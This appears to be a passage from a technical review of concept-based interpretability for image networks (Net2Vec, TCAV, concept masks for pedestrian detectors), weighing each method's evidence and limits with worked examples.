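If concepts are directions, we should be able to add and subtract them. Fong and Vedaldi did this with the conv5 vectors learned from masks and looked for the concept closest to each result. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky". "Grass" minus "green" gave "earth" and "path", "tree" minus "wood" gave "plant" and "flower", and "person" minus "torso" gave "foot" and "hand".

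These results make sense, but the cosine similarities are low, at only 0.17 for "sky" and 0.12 for "foot". In a space of 256 dimensions, the closest of 682 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 with any given vector. Concept vectors aren't random, so this comparison is rough, but it means that the evidence is the sensible names rather than the size of the cosines. Four examples are too few to show how often the arithmetic works.

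Later work sometimes states the finding more strongly than Net2Vec did. Mikriukov and colleagues cite Net2Vec for the relation "tree ≈ wood + green", but in the original result, "green" was the fifth-closest concept to "tree" minus "wood", with a cosine similarity of 0.25, behind "plant", "flower", "brush" and "bush".

### How much combinations add

On average, combinations did better than the best single channel for both tasks and at every layer of AlexNet. Even simple concepts in early layers benefited, and performance for some colours was up to four times as high. The combined masks were also more consistent. Fong and Vedaldi ranked the images of dogs and aeroplanes by IoU, leaving out those with a score of zero, and looked at examples from the whole range. The combined masks were informative for most examples, even near the bottom of the range, while those from single channels became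 interpretable only further up.

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on other networks. In segmentation, combinations of channels scored two to four times as high as single channels in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them, for example from the sound accompanying a video. They suggest that the networks trained without labels spread concepts over more channels. But a ratio can also be large because the single-channel score is very low, so comparing ratios across networks gives weaker evidence than comparing scores within one network.

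Map resolution also complicates comparisons between networks. GoogLeNet's last convolutional maps, which have 7 × 7 cells, scored below VGG16's, which have 14 × 14, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 cells scored above VGG16. A low IoU can therefore result from a coarse grid as well as from poor information about the concept.

To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest absolute weights and learned new weights for those channels. They tried different numbers of channels at conv5.

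| Task | Concepts | Channels at which average performance peaks or levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Materials, parts | 8 |
| Segmentation | Objects | 16 |
| Segmentation | Colours | 128 |
| Classification | Scenes | About 15 |
| Classification | Most other categories | By 50 |

Most concepts therefore seem to need several channels but far fewer than the full 256. These numbers are not exact counts of the channels the network uses for a concept. For parts and materials, segmentation got worse after eight channels, even though the larger sets include the same eight and training could have set the extra weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to less stable training. Individual concepts also differed from the averages. "Airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more channels, whereas "bottle" and "chair" scored poorly and got worse after the first channel, perhaps because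 their images came from several source datasets.

A combination usually gives large weights to the channels that match the concept fairly well on their own. The correlation between a channel's weight and its individual score was statistically significant for 47 per cent of concepts at conv1 and 82 per cent at conv5. Single-channel scores therefore still help identify which channels contribute to a concept, even if no single channel represents it fully.

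### Channels shared between concepts

Many channels also contribute to more than one concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15 per cent of conv1 channels were the best single match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification.

This count overstates the sharing. AlexNet's conv1 has only 64 channels in the experiments, so 682 concepts must average more than ten per channel, and the method assigns every concept a best channel even when no channel matches it well. For example, one conv1 channel was the best match for 25 concepts, with an IoU of 0.25 for "aquarium" but zero to four decimal places for "wave".

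In a stricter test, which gives better evidence, Fong and Vedaldi found 13 conv5 channels with an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts on both the training and validation images. One of them matched "horse", "sheep" and "cow" with an IoU of about 0.2 each, and seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Another matched "swimming pool", "pool table" and "aquarium". Such a channel may well respond to one consistent thing that Broden doesn't label, so a channel that matches several labels doesn't necessarily mix unrelated features.

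### Where combinations do worse

A combination can always reproduce a single channel by setting the weights of all other channels to zero. If training worked perfectly, combinations would therefore never do worse than the best single channel on the training images. They sometimes did worse on validation images. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination matched or beat the best single channel.

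| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

Fong and Vedaldi write that combinations of channels fail for "around 10%" of concepts. This is roughly right for classification but too low for segmentation in the deep layers. At conv5, a single channel did better for about 166 of the 682 concepts, or nearly a quarter. Fong and Vedaldi do note that segmentation failures increase with depth.

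Some concepts had too few training images, mostly between 10 and 100. With 256 weights to learn, the combination can fit accidental features of those images that don't recur in new ones. Choosing one channel out of 256 is much less likely to overfit in this way. The shortage of training images also explains nearly all the failures in classification. Of the 133 concepts that failed at conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100.

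Other concepts were too small. Many of the segmentation failures involved objects that fill less than 1 per cent of the image on average. One cell of a 13 × 13 map covers about 0.6 per cent of the image, so such an object takes up fewer than two cells and its outline is hard to reproduce. Fong and Vedaldi also found that the size-weighted loss made training unstable. The maps become coarser in deeper layers, which helps explain why failures increase with depth.

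Both problems arise from the labelled data, the size of the maps or the way the weights are learned, so they do not show that the network lacks the concept. More or larger examples might remove them.

### What a good IoU proves

A high IoU on validation images shows that a linear rule can recover the concept's location from the layer. Mikriukov and colleagues similarly argue that if a simple combination of channels can reconstruct the mask, the network must store information about the concept. The score has to be well above what a trivial mask achieves. Marking every pixel gives an IoU equal to the share of the images that the concept fills, so an IoU of 0.3 is strong for an eye but no better than marking every pixel for a sky that fills a third of the picture.

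Net2Vec tests for a weaker property than Network Dissection does. Rotating a layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did, removes most single-channel matches. A weighted combination without thresholds still produces exactly the same sums if its weights are rotated in the same way. A good concept vector therefore shows that the layer contains the information in linear form, whether or not any single channel matches the concept.

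A low IoU is harder to interpret. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes that the score depends on both the quality of the labelled data and how well the network encodes the concept. The network may also represent the concept in a form that no linear rule can recover, which Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge as a limit of their approach.

Even a perfect IoU doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Replacing the weights in all layers after conv5 with random values would ruin the network's predictions but leave the IoU of every conv5 concept vector unchanged. Schwalbe and Schels therefore treat the quality of a concept vector and the concept's effect on the decision as separate measurements.

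## TCAV: from example images to a class's sensitivity

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how a concept affects a network's output, which IoU does not capture. Given a concept such as "striped" and a class such as "zebra", it estimates how many zebra pictures would get a higher zebra score if their representation inside the network shifted slightly towards "striped". Kim and colleagues designed it for people with little knowledge of machine learning, who might want to test a finished network for concepts that its developers never considered. The user defines a concept by collecting pictures that show it. These pictures need no masks and don't have to come from the network's training data.

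### From pictures to a concept vector

The user chooses a layer and gathers images of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and random images for comparison. TCAV then trains a linear probe on the layer's activations to tell the two sets apart.

The probe's decision boundary is the set of points where its output, w·h + b, is zero. The weight vector w is perpendicular (normal) to this boundary and points towards the side with the concept images. Scaled to length 1, w is the concept activation vector (CAV).

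A CAV has a weight for every channel at every position, because Kim and colleagues flatten the activation maps into one long list, whereas Net2Vec's concept vectors have only one weight per channel. So many weights make overfitting easy. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained such probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, so only accuracy on new images is informative.

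Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images at each layer. Colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while objects and people became easier in the deeper layers.

### From the vector to a score

The rest of the network turns the layer's activations into one number per class, called the logit, which it then converts into a probability. TCAV measures how fast the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. This rate is the directional derivative:

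S(x) = lim (ε→0) [ g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x)) ] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the activations of image x, v is the CAV, and g_k is the part of the network that computes the logit of class k from those activations. The gradient ∇g_k gives the rate at which the logit changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four pictures of zebras.

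| Picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.2) | 0.14 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.2 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75.

The score does not depend on the size of the derivatives. If the second gradient were (−10, 5), its derivative would be −2 and the average over the four pictures would fall from 0.185 to −0.265, but the score would still be 0.75. A concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount in every picture gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues accept this because a share is easy to interpret, and they mention that one could use the sizes instead. Brown and Kvinge (2021) do so in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* by averaging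 the derivatives.

A derivative also measures only the effect of a very small shift from the current activations, so it doesn't show what the network would do if the stripes disappeared from the picture.

### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random sets. CAVs from random sets have a TCAV score of 0.5 on average, because each vector is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a vector reverses the sign of every derivative. But a single random CAV can easily score close to 0 or 1. If the gradients for all the zebra pictures point in roughly the same direction, almost any vector will give nearly all of them a derivative of the same sign.

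Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and a new batch of random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, and halve the significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to reduce false positives. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

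A statistically significant effect can be small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 500 runs has a standard error of only about 0.0045. A mean of 0.52 would then pass the test easily, even though the concept raises the logit for only slightly more than half of the pictures.

*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reported that results vary significantly with the random seed, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed why in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this on image, text and tabular data. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off as N increased.

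They attribute this to images whose derivative is close to zero. Suppose the derivative for the third zebra picture approaches 0 instead of 0.14 as N grows. Each estimate will still be slightly positive or slightly negative depending on the random images, so the score keeps switching between 0.5 and 0.75, however precise the CAV becomes.

Averaging over independent runs reduces this variance in proportion to the number of runs. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available random images among many runs of modest size, which supports Kim and colleagues' procedure. Wenkmann and Garreau analyze only the variation that comes from the random images. They treat the concept images as fixed, so their analysis can't show whether those images represent the concept well.

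### Relative CAVs

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. To distinguish between them, Kim and colleagues trained relative CAVs, using images of the related concepts in place of the random images. For "striped", for example, they trained the probe to separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments.

The score then has a different meaning, since a high relative score for "striped" could come from stripes raising the class's logit or from dots and meshes lowering it.

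### Kim and colleagues' experiments

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers, for concepts that were not among the networks' classes. "Red" was important for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Striped" was the most important texture for zebras in every layer where the CAVs passed the significance test. Most people would expect these results, so they are mainly a check on the method.

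Other results pointed to biases. The networks had no classes for gender or race, but the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which earlier researchers had suspected after examining individual images. The racial concept's effect was stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas texture affected the zebra class in earlier layers.

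In the experiment with only thirty pictures per concept, "arms" came out as more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts. Other researchers had already generated an image to activate a network's dumbbell neuron, and it showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Thirty pictures can therefore be enough, though a single class with a known answer doesn't show how often they are.

The experiment with captioned photographs is a better test, because the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions gives an approximate right answer to compare with TCAV's results. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. For each network and class, they made one CAV from pictures of the class and another from its captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

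For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy on images without captions, and the picture always had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose as more of the training captions were wrong. This agreement is encouraging, but accuracy without captions is an imperfect standard because a network might recognise a cab without a caption and still rely on the caption when there is one.

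The fifty people who judged heatmaps for two of these networks did barely better than chance, and whenever one heatmap method led them to the right answer, the other did not. No comparable group interpreted TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against these heatmaps more than it is evidence that people understand TCAV.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it gave a fairly high score to aneurysms that are more typical of level 2. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and this score suggested a possible cause. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

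### What else the concept images have in common

Like Net2Vec's vectors from image-level labels, a CAV can partly represent the setting where a concept usually appears, and adding more random images cannot fix this. If every "striped" photograph shows an animal outdoors, the CAV may represent any mixture of the stripes, the animal and the grass. It would probably still give "zebra" a high score, because zebras are animals that live outdoors.

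The t-test offers no protection, because the concept images are the same in all 500 runs.

A CAV can pick up associations from its example images. Kim and colleagues made a CAV from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. Pinstripes came first, presumably because many of the executives wore suits. Kim and colleagues recommend sorting images this way to find biases in concept images.

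Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured the problem more systematically. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe with these false positives, instead of horse images, as its positive examples. They repeated this for all 148 concepts and tested both kinds of probe on new images with and without the concept.

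On average, the ordinary probes were 81 per cent accurate and the probes trained without the concept were 74 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs of "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

This is strong evidence that good probe accuracy doesn't establish what a CAV represents, but weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary CAV comes from the background. Some of the false positives may show animals that look like horses, so the second probe could have learned about legs and manes as well as fields. The high cosine similarity is also partly due to how the second probe's training images were selected, since they came from the first probe's results.

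Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring how well a CAV matches its concept separately from the CAV's accuracy. One of their measures is a segmentation score, which again requires masks, at least for checking the CAV.

### Better negative images

In the zebra example, the user could add striped shirts and awnings to the concept images, and replace the random images with photographs of plain-coloured animals outdoors. Animals and grass would then no longer predict the label. A relative CAV can have the same effect if the striped and dotted images are similar kinds of photographs, because much of what they share will cancel out. But if the striped images show animals and the dotted ones show dresses, the probe can still separate them without using the pattern. Both methods require the user to know which features to match.

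Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* how a poor choice of negatives can make probes less accurate. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for features that dermatologists use, with 70 images per concept. When the negatives were random images of skin, the probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60 and 75 per cent.

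The new CAVs had a different fault, in that those for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was closest to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this is because the two concepts shared the same negative examples, so both probes could succeed by detecting any vascular structures. A relative CAV that contrasts regular with irregular structures would address this directly, but they did not test one.

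With either set of negatives, irregular features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores were often consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores. An auditor who looked only at the scores and their statistical significance would probably have accepted them.

Sometimes the concepts are correlated in the network's own training data. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, and trained a network on a version in which only triangles could be red. "Red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", but not when any shape could be any colour. They consider the high score misleading because the network made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles.

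That argument is not conclusive. If only triangles were red in the test images too, the network could have used red as a sign of a triangle without making any mistakes. The TCAV score alone doesn't show whether the network uses red or whether the CAV for "red" partly represents triangles. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and, when a score is high, considering that the CAV may partly represent a related concept.

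### When the probe compensates for unrelated signals

A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the concept even if the concept images have nothing else in common. For example, a layer might have two activations, where the concept raises the first by 1 and doesn't affect the second. Glare is equally common with and without the concept, and raises both activations by the same random amount. The concept's direction is (1, 0), but the most accurate probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the glare, so its weights point along (1, −1).

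Suppose a class's logit depends only on the second activation. The concept has no effect on this class. But the derivative along the probe's unit-length CAV is −0.71 for every image, so TCAV would show the concept lowering the class's logit in all of them.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors. They propose a pattern-based CAV, which describes how the activations change with the label instead of how best to predict the label from the activations. With yes-or-no labels, this CAV is the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the other images. In the example, the glare has the same mean in both sets and cancels, so the CAV is (1, 0) and the derivative is 0.

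They tested this on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images. They defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as a wing or beak, and varied the other parts at random, so a network had to use the defining part to recognise the class. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. In two of the three networks, pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme score possible, while the usual CAVs gave less extreme scores. In the third, all the methods did equally well. The test measured distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a score that wrongly showed a negative effect would also have counted as a success.

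In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts such as a timestamp into images and compared each image's activations with and without the concept. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true change in activations at every convolutional layer of VGG16, while the usual CAVs were better at separating the two sets of images. A classifier's weights are therefore better for detecting a concept, but a difference of means is usually better for TCAV and takes less computing time.

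This repair doesn't solve the problem of the animals outdoors. If glare were more common in the concept images, the means would differ in glare as well. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future research. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) takes up this problem and points out that the usual methods, including theirs, compute each CAV separately.

### Layers and positions

A CAV is specific to one layer, and the score can change from one layer to the next. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at another, even though probes decoded shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at both layers.

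To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compared the significant scores for 16 concepts and 6 classes across the layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. For about 2 per cent of the combinations, the layers were evenly split between a positive and a negative influence. For 14 per cent, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Most combinations were therefore fairly consistent across layers, but a user who tests a single layer can't tell whether a combination is one of the exceptions.

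Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several. If the layers give conflicting results, as they did for rulers in the melanoma images, the test is inconclusive. This rule is sensible, but it gives no way to tell which layer is right.

CAVs can also depend on position because they have a separate weight for each cell of the activation maps. If the stripes are always on the left of the concept images, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". A user can detect this by reshaping the weights to match the maps and measuring how large they are at each position. In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders had its largest weights near the top of the image. Flipping the concept images at random made the probes more accurate but barely evened out the weights.

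Deliberately making CAVs depend on position can be useful for testing whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of an image, then made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often scored no higher than CAVs made from random images.

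### Altered concept images

Because a CAV depends on a small number of concept images, someone who can alter those images can influence the result. Brown and Kvinge showed that slight changes to the pixels could make "scaly" seem much less important for snakes, or "corgi" seem important for honeycombs. The strength of the effect varied by concept, class and layer. They repeated the analysis with 70 different sets of random images, so repeated training does not prevent the attack. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a theoretical comparison of ways to compute CAVs, also presents an attack on TCAV.

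This requires deliberate tampering, so it matters most when the concept images come from someone with an interest in the outcome, such as the developer of the network under audit. Brown and Kvinge conclude that the explanation process needs protection as well as the model. An auditor can reduce the risk by collecting the concept images independently.

### TCAV in medicine

Researchers still use TCAV in medicine, on both images and other data. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* applies it to electrocardiograms, with nine sets of concept examples. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* includes it among several methods for explaining a classifier that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles.

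In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) also asked doctors what they thought of the results. Their network sorts images from inside the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. They tested it for two concepts, "polyp" (a growth that can become cancerous) and "instrument", using 20 pairs of positive and negative image sets for each. "Polyp" scored 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class in all 20 runs. "Instrument" was not significant for either class, which is reassuring because instruments appear in both kinds of image.

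All the abnormal test images contained polyps and none of the normal ones did, so a CAV that represented abnormal tissue in general could have produced the same scores as one that represented polyps.

Of the five experienced gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations, three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores and two a negative one. One thought the scores could help check whether the model uses the right patterns, while another found that they contained too little information. Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tried was ready for clinical use, but that the explanations could help researchers and developers.

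They also used an unsupervised method on the same network and found that some "normal" classifications relied on a small green inset that displays the endoscope's position. Nobody had chosen this inset as a concept to test with TCAV.

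## Checking object detectors for driving with concept masks

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Some of the most detailed work with concept masks tests whether pedestrian detectors represent body parts. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022), a doctoral thesis supported by the car supplier Continental, uses the example of a detector that can trigger emergency braking. The car may hit a person the detector misses, or endanger the traffic behind by braking for a person who isn't there.

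A street scene usually contains many objects. The image-level label "leg" is true of almost any picture of a busy pavement, so it is little help in checking whether the network detects a particular pedestrian's leg. A researcher could train a probe on whole images and trace its score back to the pixels, but Schwalbe notes that this assumes only one instance of the concept per image. TCAV's vectors also become very long on the large images that detectors use. Net2Vec's segmentation variant avoids both problems and can locate several legs in the same picture.

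### Adapting Net2Vec

Schwalbe's changes to Net2Vec made it usable for parts of objects and for large detectors. She dropped the activation thresholds, used the Adam optimiser, raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, and reduced the batch size from 64 images to 8. Training takes at most five passes through the data instead of thirty.

The new loss, Dice loss, compares the predicted mask M with the concept mask L:

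loss = 1 − 2 Σ(M · L) / (Σ M + Σ L)

If a concept fills 1 per cent of an image, a mask that marks every pixel has a Dice loss of 1 − 0.02/1.01, or about 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1. Under Net2Vec's loss, the same useless mask gets half the reward of a perfect one.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, found that concept outputs trained with Dice loss could be badly overconfident or underconfident, which is a drawback when the outputs have to serve as probabilities. For the detector Mask R-CNN, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.62 with Dice loss and 0.15 with standard cross-entropy, so they went back to cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the cut-off for turning outputs into masks needs tuning. For "ankle", the IoU was 0.13 at the usual cut-off of 0.5 and 0.21 at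 0.16.

### Masks drawn from keypoints

The photographs in these studies came from MS COCO, a public dataset with keypoints for more than 150,000 people. A program drew the body-part masks from the keypoints, so nobody traced the outlines by hand. It drew a filled circle for an eye, wrist or ankle. It drew thick lines connecting the shoulder, elbow and wrist for an arm, and the hip, knee and ankle for a leg. The first study also used wrists and ankles to represent hands and feet.

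The thickness depends on the person's height in the picture, which the program estimates from the distances between keypoints and standard body proportions. It takes the largest estimate, because a limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is. When Schwalbe inspected the results, the estimates were within about 10 per cent of the correct height.

Mask-based analysis can therefore start from a label that takes less work to make, but the masks are closer to stick figures than to outlines. If the line covers only half the width of an arm, a concept vector that outlines the arm perfectly gets an IoU of 0.5. Researchers also choose the line's thickness, which was 2.5 per cent of body height in one study and 5 per cent in another. The IoU is thus more useful for comparing concept vectors tested on the same masks than as an absolute measure of quality.

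The program systematically overestimates the height of children and draws their body parts too large. Schwalbe calls the approximation inherently unfair and advises against using it to train models for critical applications. An audit of a pedestrian detector would have to check separately how well the detector represents children. If a keypoint is missing, the program may draw only part of a limb or none of it.

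### Near and distant pedestrians

A detector that represents nearby legs well and distant ones badly could be dangerous in a car that has to brake early. In her study of size invariance, Schwalbe tested for this in Mask R-CNN and two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, using the concepts leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. She sorted people by their estimated height relative to the image into "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33, which includes people who extend beyond the frame). Each group had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every body part.

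Schwalbe first trained concept vectors on people of all sizes and tested them on each group. The IoU differed between groups, but by no more than she expected, given that IoU penalises errors on small objects more heavily. She gives no figure for the expected difference, so a mild bias against distant people could have gone undetected.

She then trained separate vectors for each group. Training on one size sometimes gave worse results for that size than training on all sizes, which suggests that the network represents near and distant body parts in partly the same way. In the best layers, each group's vector had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the vector for "far" differed the most. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the vectors are clearly related but not interchangeable. The best weighted sum of the three group vectors had a cosine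 of no more than 0.95 with the vector for all sizes.

Schwalbe concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size. The evidence supports a large shared component for body parts in these three networks. It doesn't establish that Mask R-CNN finds distant pedestrians as reliably as near ones. Testing that would require counting how many it misses at each distance.

### Rules that flag missed people

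Once a detector has concept outputs for body parts, a program can compare them with its detections. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tested the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" on Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, using the concepts eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. If the concept outputs indicate a leg where the detector reports nobody, the detector may have missed someone.

The check runs while the detector is in use and needs no further labels:

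1. The concept vectors give every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for each body part. The program combines these into a single value a for "body part".
2. Each pixel inside a predicted person box gets the box's confidence score b. Pixels outside all person boxes get 0.
3. The alarm value for the pixel is a × (1 − b).
4. The program averages the alarm values over every window of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head, and takes the highest average as the alarm value for the image.

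A pixel with a = 0.9 and no person box has an alarm value of 0.9. If it lies inside a person box with a score of 0.95, the value falls to 0.045. This calculation is one of several the researchers tried that use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Fuzzy values helped mainly when nobody had tuned the alarm threshold. With tuning, yes-or-no values did almost as well.

They also tested the reverse rule, that a predicted person should have a body part, to find boxes that contain nobody. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing would give 0.5.

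| Error to find | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed people, pixel by pixel | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Missed people, image by image | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Person boxes that contain nobody | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The image-level results are modest. Schwalbe and colleagues report that for EfficientDet the check can find at least 98 per cent of the faulty images, with at least 60 per cent of its alarms correct. The value of this result depends on how many images are faulty. They put the share at 27.7 per cent, but this is too low to fit EfficientDet's other scores, which suggest a share close to 60 per cent. If the share is that high, flagging every image would do about as well.

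A stricter threshold is more useful. If it is set so that the check finds only a tenth of the faulty images, at least 95 per cent of the alarms for EfficientDet can be correct. This could help developers choose images to inspect, but a car couldn't rely on the check to catch missed pedestrians.

The high scores for empty boxes also need context, since only 1.6 per cent of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's counted as false. With errors this rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when their rate is low. The best F1 score, which is high only if most alarms are correct and most errors are found, was about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet.

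The images that broke the first rule most clearly were more informative. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object divided the view of them into separate parts. Developers can respond to both faults by adding similar images to the training data.

Schwalbe and colleagues also found features of people confused with those of animals and puppets. The concept vectors may be partly responsible. As in Net2Vec, they were trained only on images that contain the concept, so they had few examples from which to learn that a dog's leg or a puppet's arm doesn't count. An alarm can therefore come from a mistaken concept output as well as from a missed person.

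The check raises no alarm when the concept outputs and the person boxes both miss a pedestrian. This can happen if the early layers of the network they share fail to register the person. A second sensor or a separately trained network would give a more independent check.

### Comparing networks

Concept vectors can also help to compare detectors. Vectors from different networks can't be compared directly, because they have different lengths and their entries refer to different channels. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) instead compares how the vectors respond to the same photographs. It uses three detectors with different designs (YOLOv5, SSD and a version of R-CNN), all trained on MS COCO.

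This study used image patches instead of hand-made masks. The researchers ran an unsupervised method called ICE on YOLOv5 to find patches that activated it in similar ways, and selected 100 each for "legs", "head" and "torso". They pasted the patches onto random noise to make concept images, and trained CAVs with one weight per channel. For each of 200 photographs, they calculated the cosine similarity between each CAV and its layer's averaged activations. This gave each layer 200 numbers per concept, which they correlated between layers to measure how similar the layers were.

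Layers at the same relative depth tended to be the most similar, so a layer halfway through one network resembled one about halfway through another. R-CNN was a partial exception, because its early and middle layers both resembled the same layers of the other networks. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the design of its blocks.

They also compared the networks without choosing concepts in advance, by running ICE on each one and measuring how much the resulting masks overlapped. On celebrity portraits, all five patterns in a layer of one network (hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background) had counterparts in the other two networks. This is a best case, because they had picked the most similar layers by inspection. On the more varied MS COCO photographs, some patterns had no counterpart or no clear meaning.

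These results are good evidence that different designs can learn similar features from the same training data. They are weaker evidence about the named concepts, because the patches for "legs", "head" and "torso" came from YOLOv5's activations and may suit that network better than the others.

Similarity also doesn't show which network is better. The rule study addresses this more directly by comparing how well the concept vectors match the masks.

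| Concept | IoU, Mask R-CNN | IoU, EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Mask R-CNN did better on all five concepts and was also better at locating people. This fits the idea that a good representation of body parts helps detection, but Mask R-CNN is about three times as large, and its size could explain both results.

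### From representation to safety

In the car industry, a safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Schwalbe proposes concept analysis as one source of this evidence. For example, the argument might be that the detector represents legs and uses them to recognise people, so it will find a pedestrian whose upper body is hidden behind a parked car.

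Concept masks support the first premise, because a vector that locates legs well in new photographs shows that the layer contains information about legs. We can be less certain about what the vector itself represents. *Concept activation vectors* warns that CAVs can depend strongly on the somewhat arbitrary choice of examples without the concept, and the confusion with animals and puppets may be an example of this.

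The second premise needs other evidence, and the rule study gives a good reason not to assume it. In every correct alarm, a layer registered a body part but the detector still found no person there, so representing a leg is not enough for the network to detect a pedestrian.

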